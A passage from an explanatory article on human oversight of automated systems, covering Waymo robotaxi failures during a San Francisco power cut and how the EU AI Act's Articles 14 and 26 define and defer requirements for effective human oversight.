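At least three Waymo cars also hindered emergency services during the delays, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline emergency crews use to reach Waymo. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. Treating each car as a separate request makes it difficult to prioritize them.

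Stopping is therefore safe only if the car stops somewhere suitable. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over during the power cut, sent them back to their depots in waves, and later updated the software to recognise regional power cuts. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for state standards covering emergencies and major events in July 2026, after more gridlock involving Waymo cars on Independence Day.

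Silent failures also remain a problem because they prompt no request for help. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. A car's ability to detect its own limits matters more when there is no human backup.

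### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mostly follows the second position, that people can supervise machines under the right conditions. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duties of providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to choose suitable overseers. Together, the two articles address most of the five conditions, but in general terms:

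| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A way to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | How many seconds or minutes the person must have |
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output | What share of failures they must catch |
| Authority | Overseers have authority and can disregard or reverse the output | Whether productivity targets discourage them from doing so |
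| Skill | Overseers have competence and training | Whether anyone tests their skill without the AI |
| Manageable workload | Overseers have the "necessary support" | How many decisions they can review, and for how long |

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how a system's design and setting cause the bias. Compliance is also hard to test, because an inspector can confirm that a stop button exists much more easily than that someone will press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily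 establish whether oversight is effective.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. If each person wrongly accepted 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept only 4% of them. But both are checking a match proposed by the same machine, so they may well make the same mistake.

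Article 14 requires a control that lets a person stop the system, but it does not generally require the system to reach a safe state if nobody uses that control. UN Regulation 157 does require this of Level 3 cars. Cars and aircraft largely fall under their own safety rules instead of Article 14.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement is 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Regulators could use the delay to define effective oversight, for example by requiring providers and deployers to measure how many realistic, rare failures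 their overseers catch.
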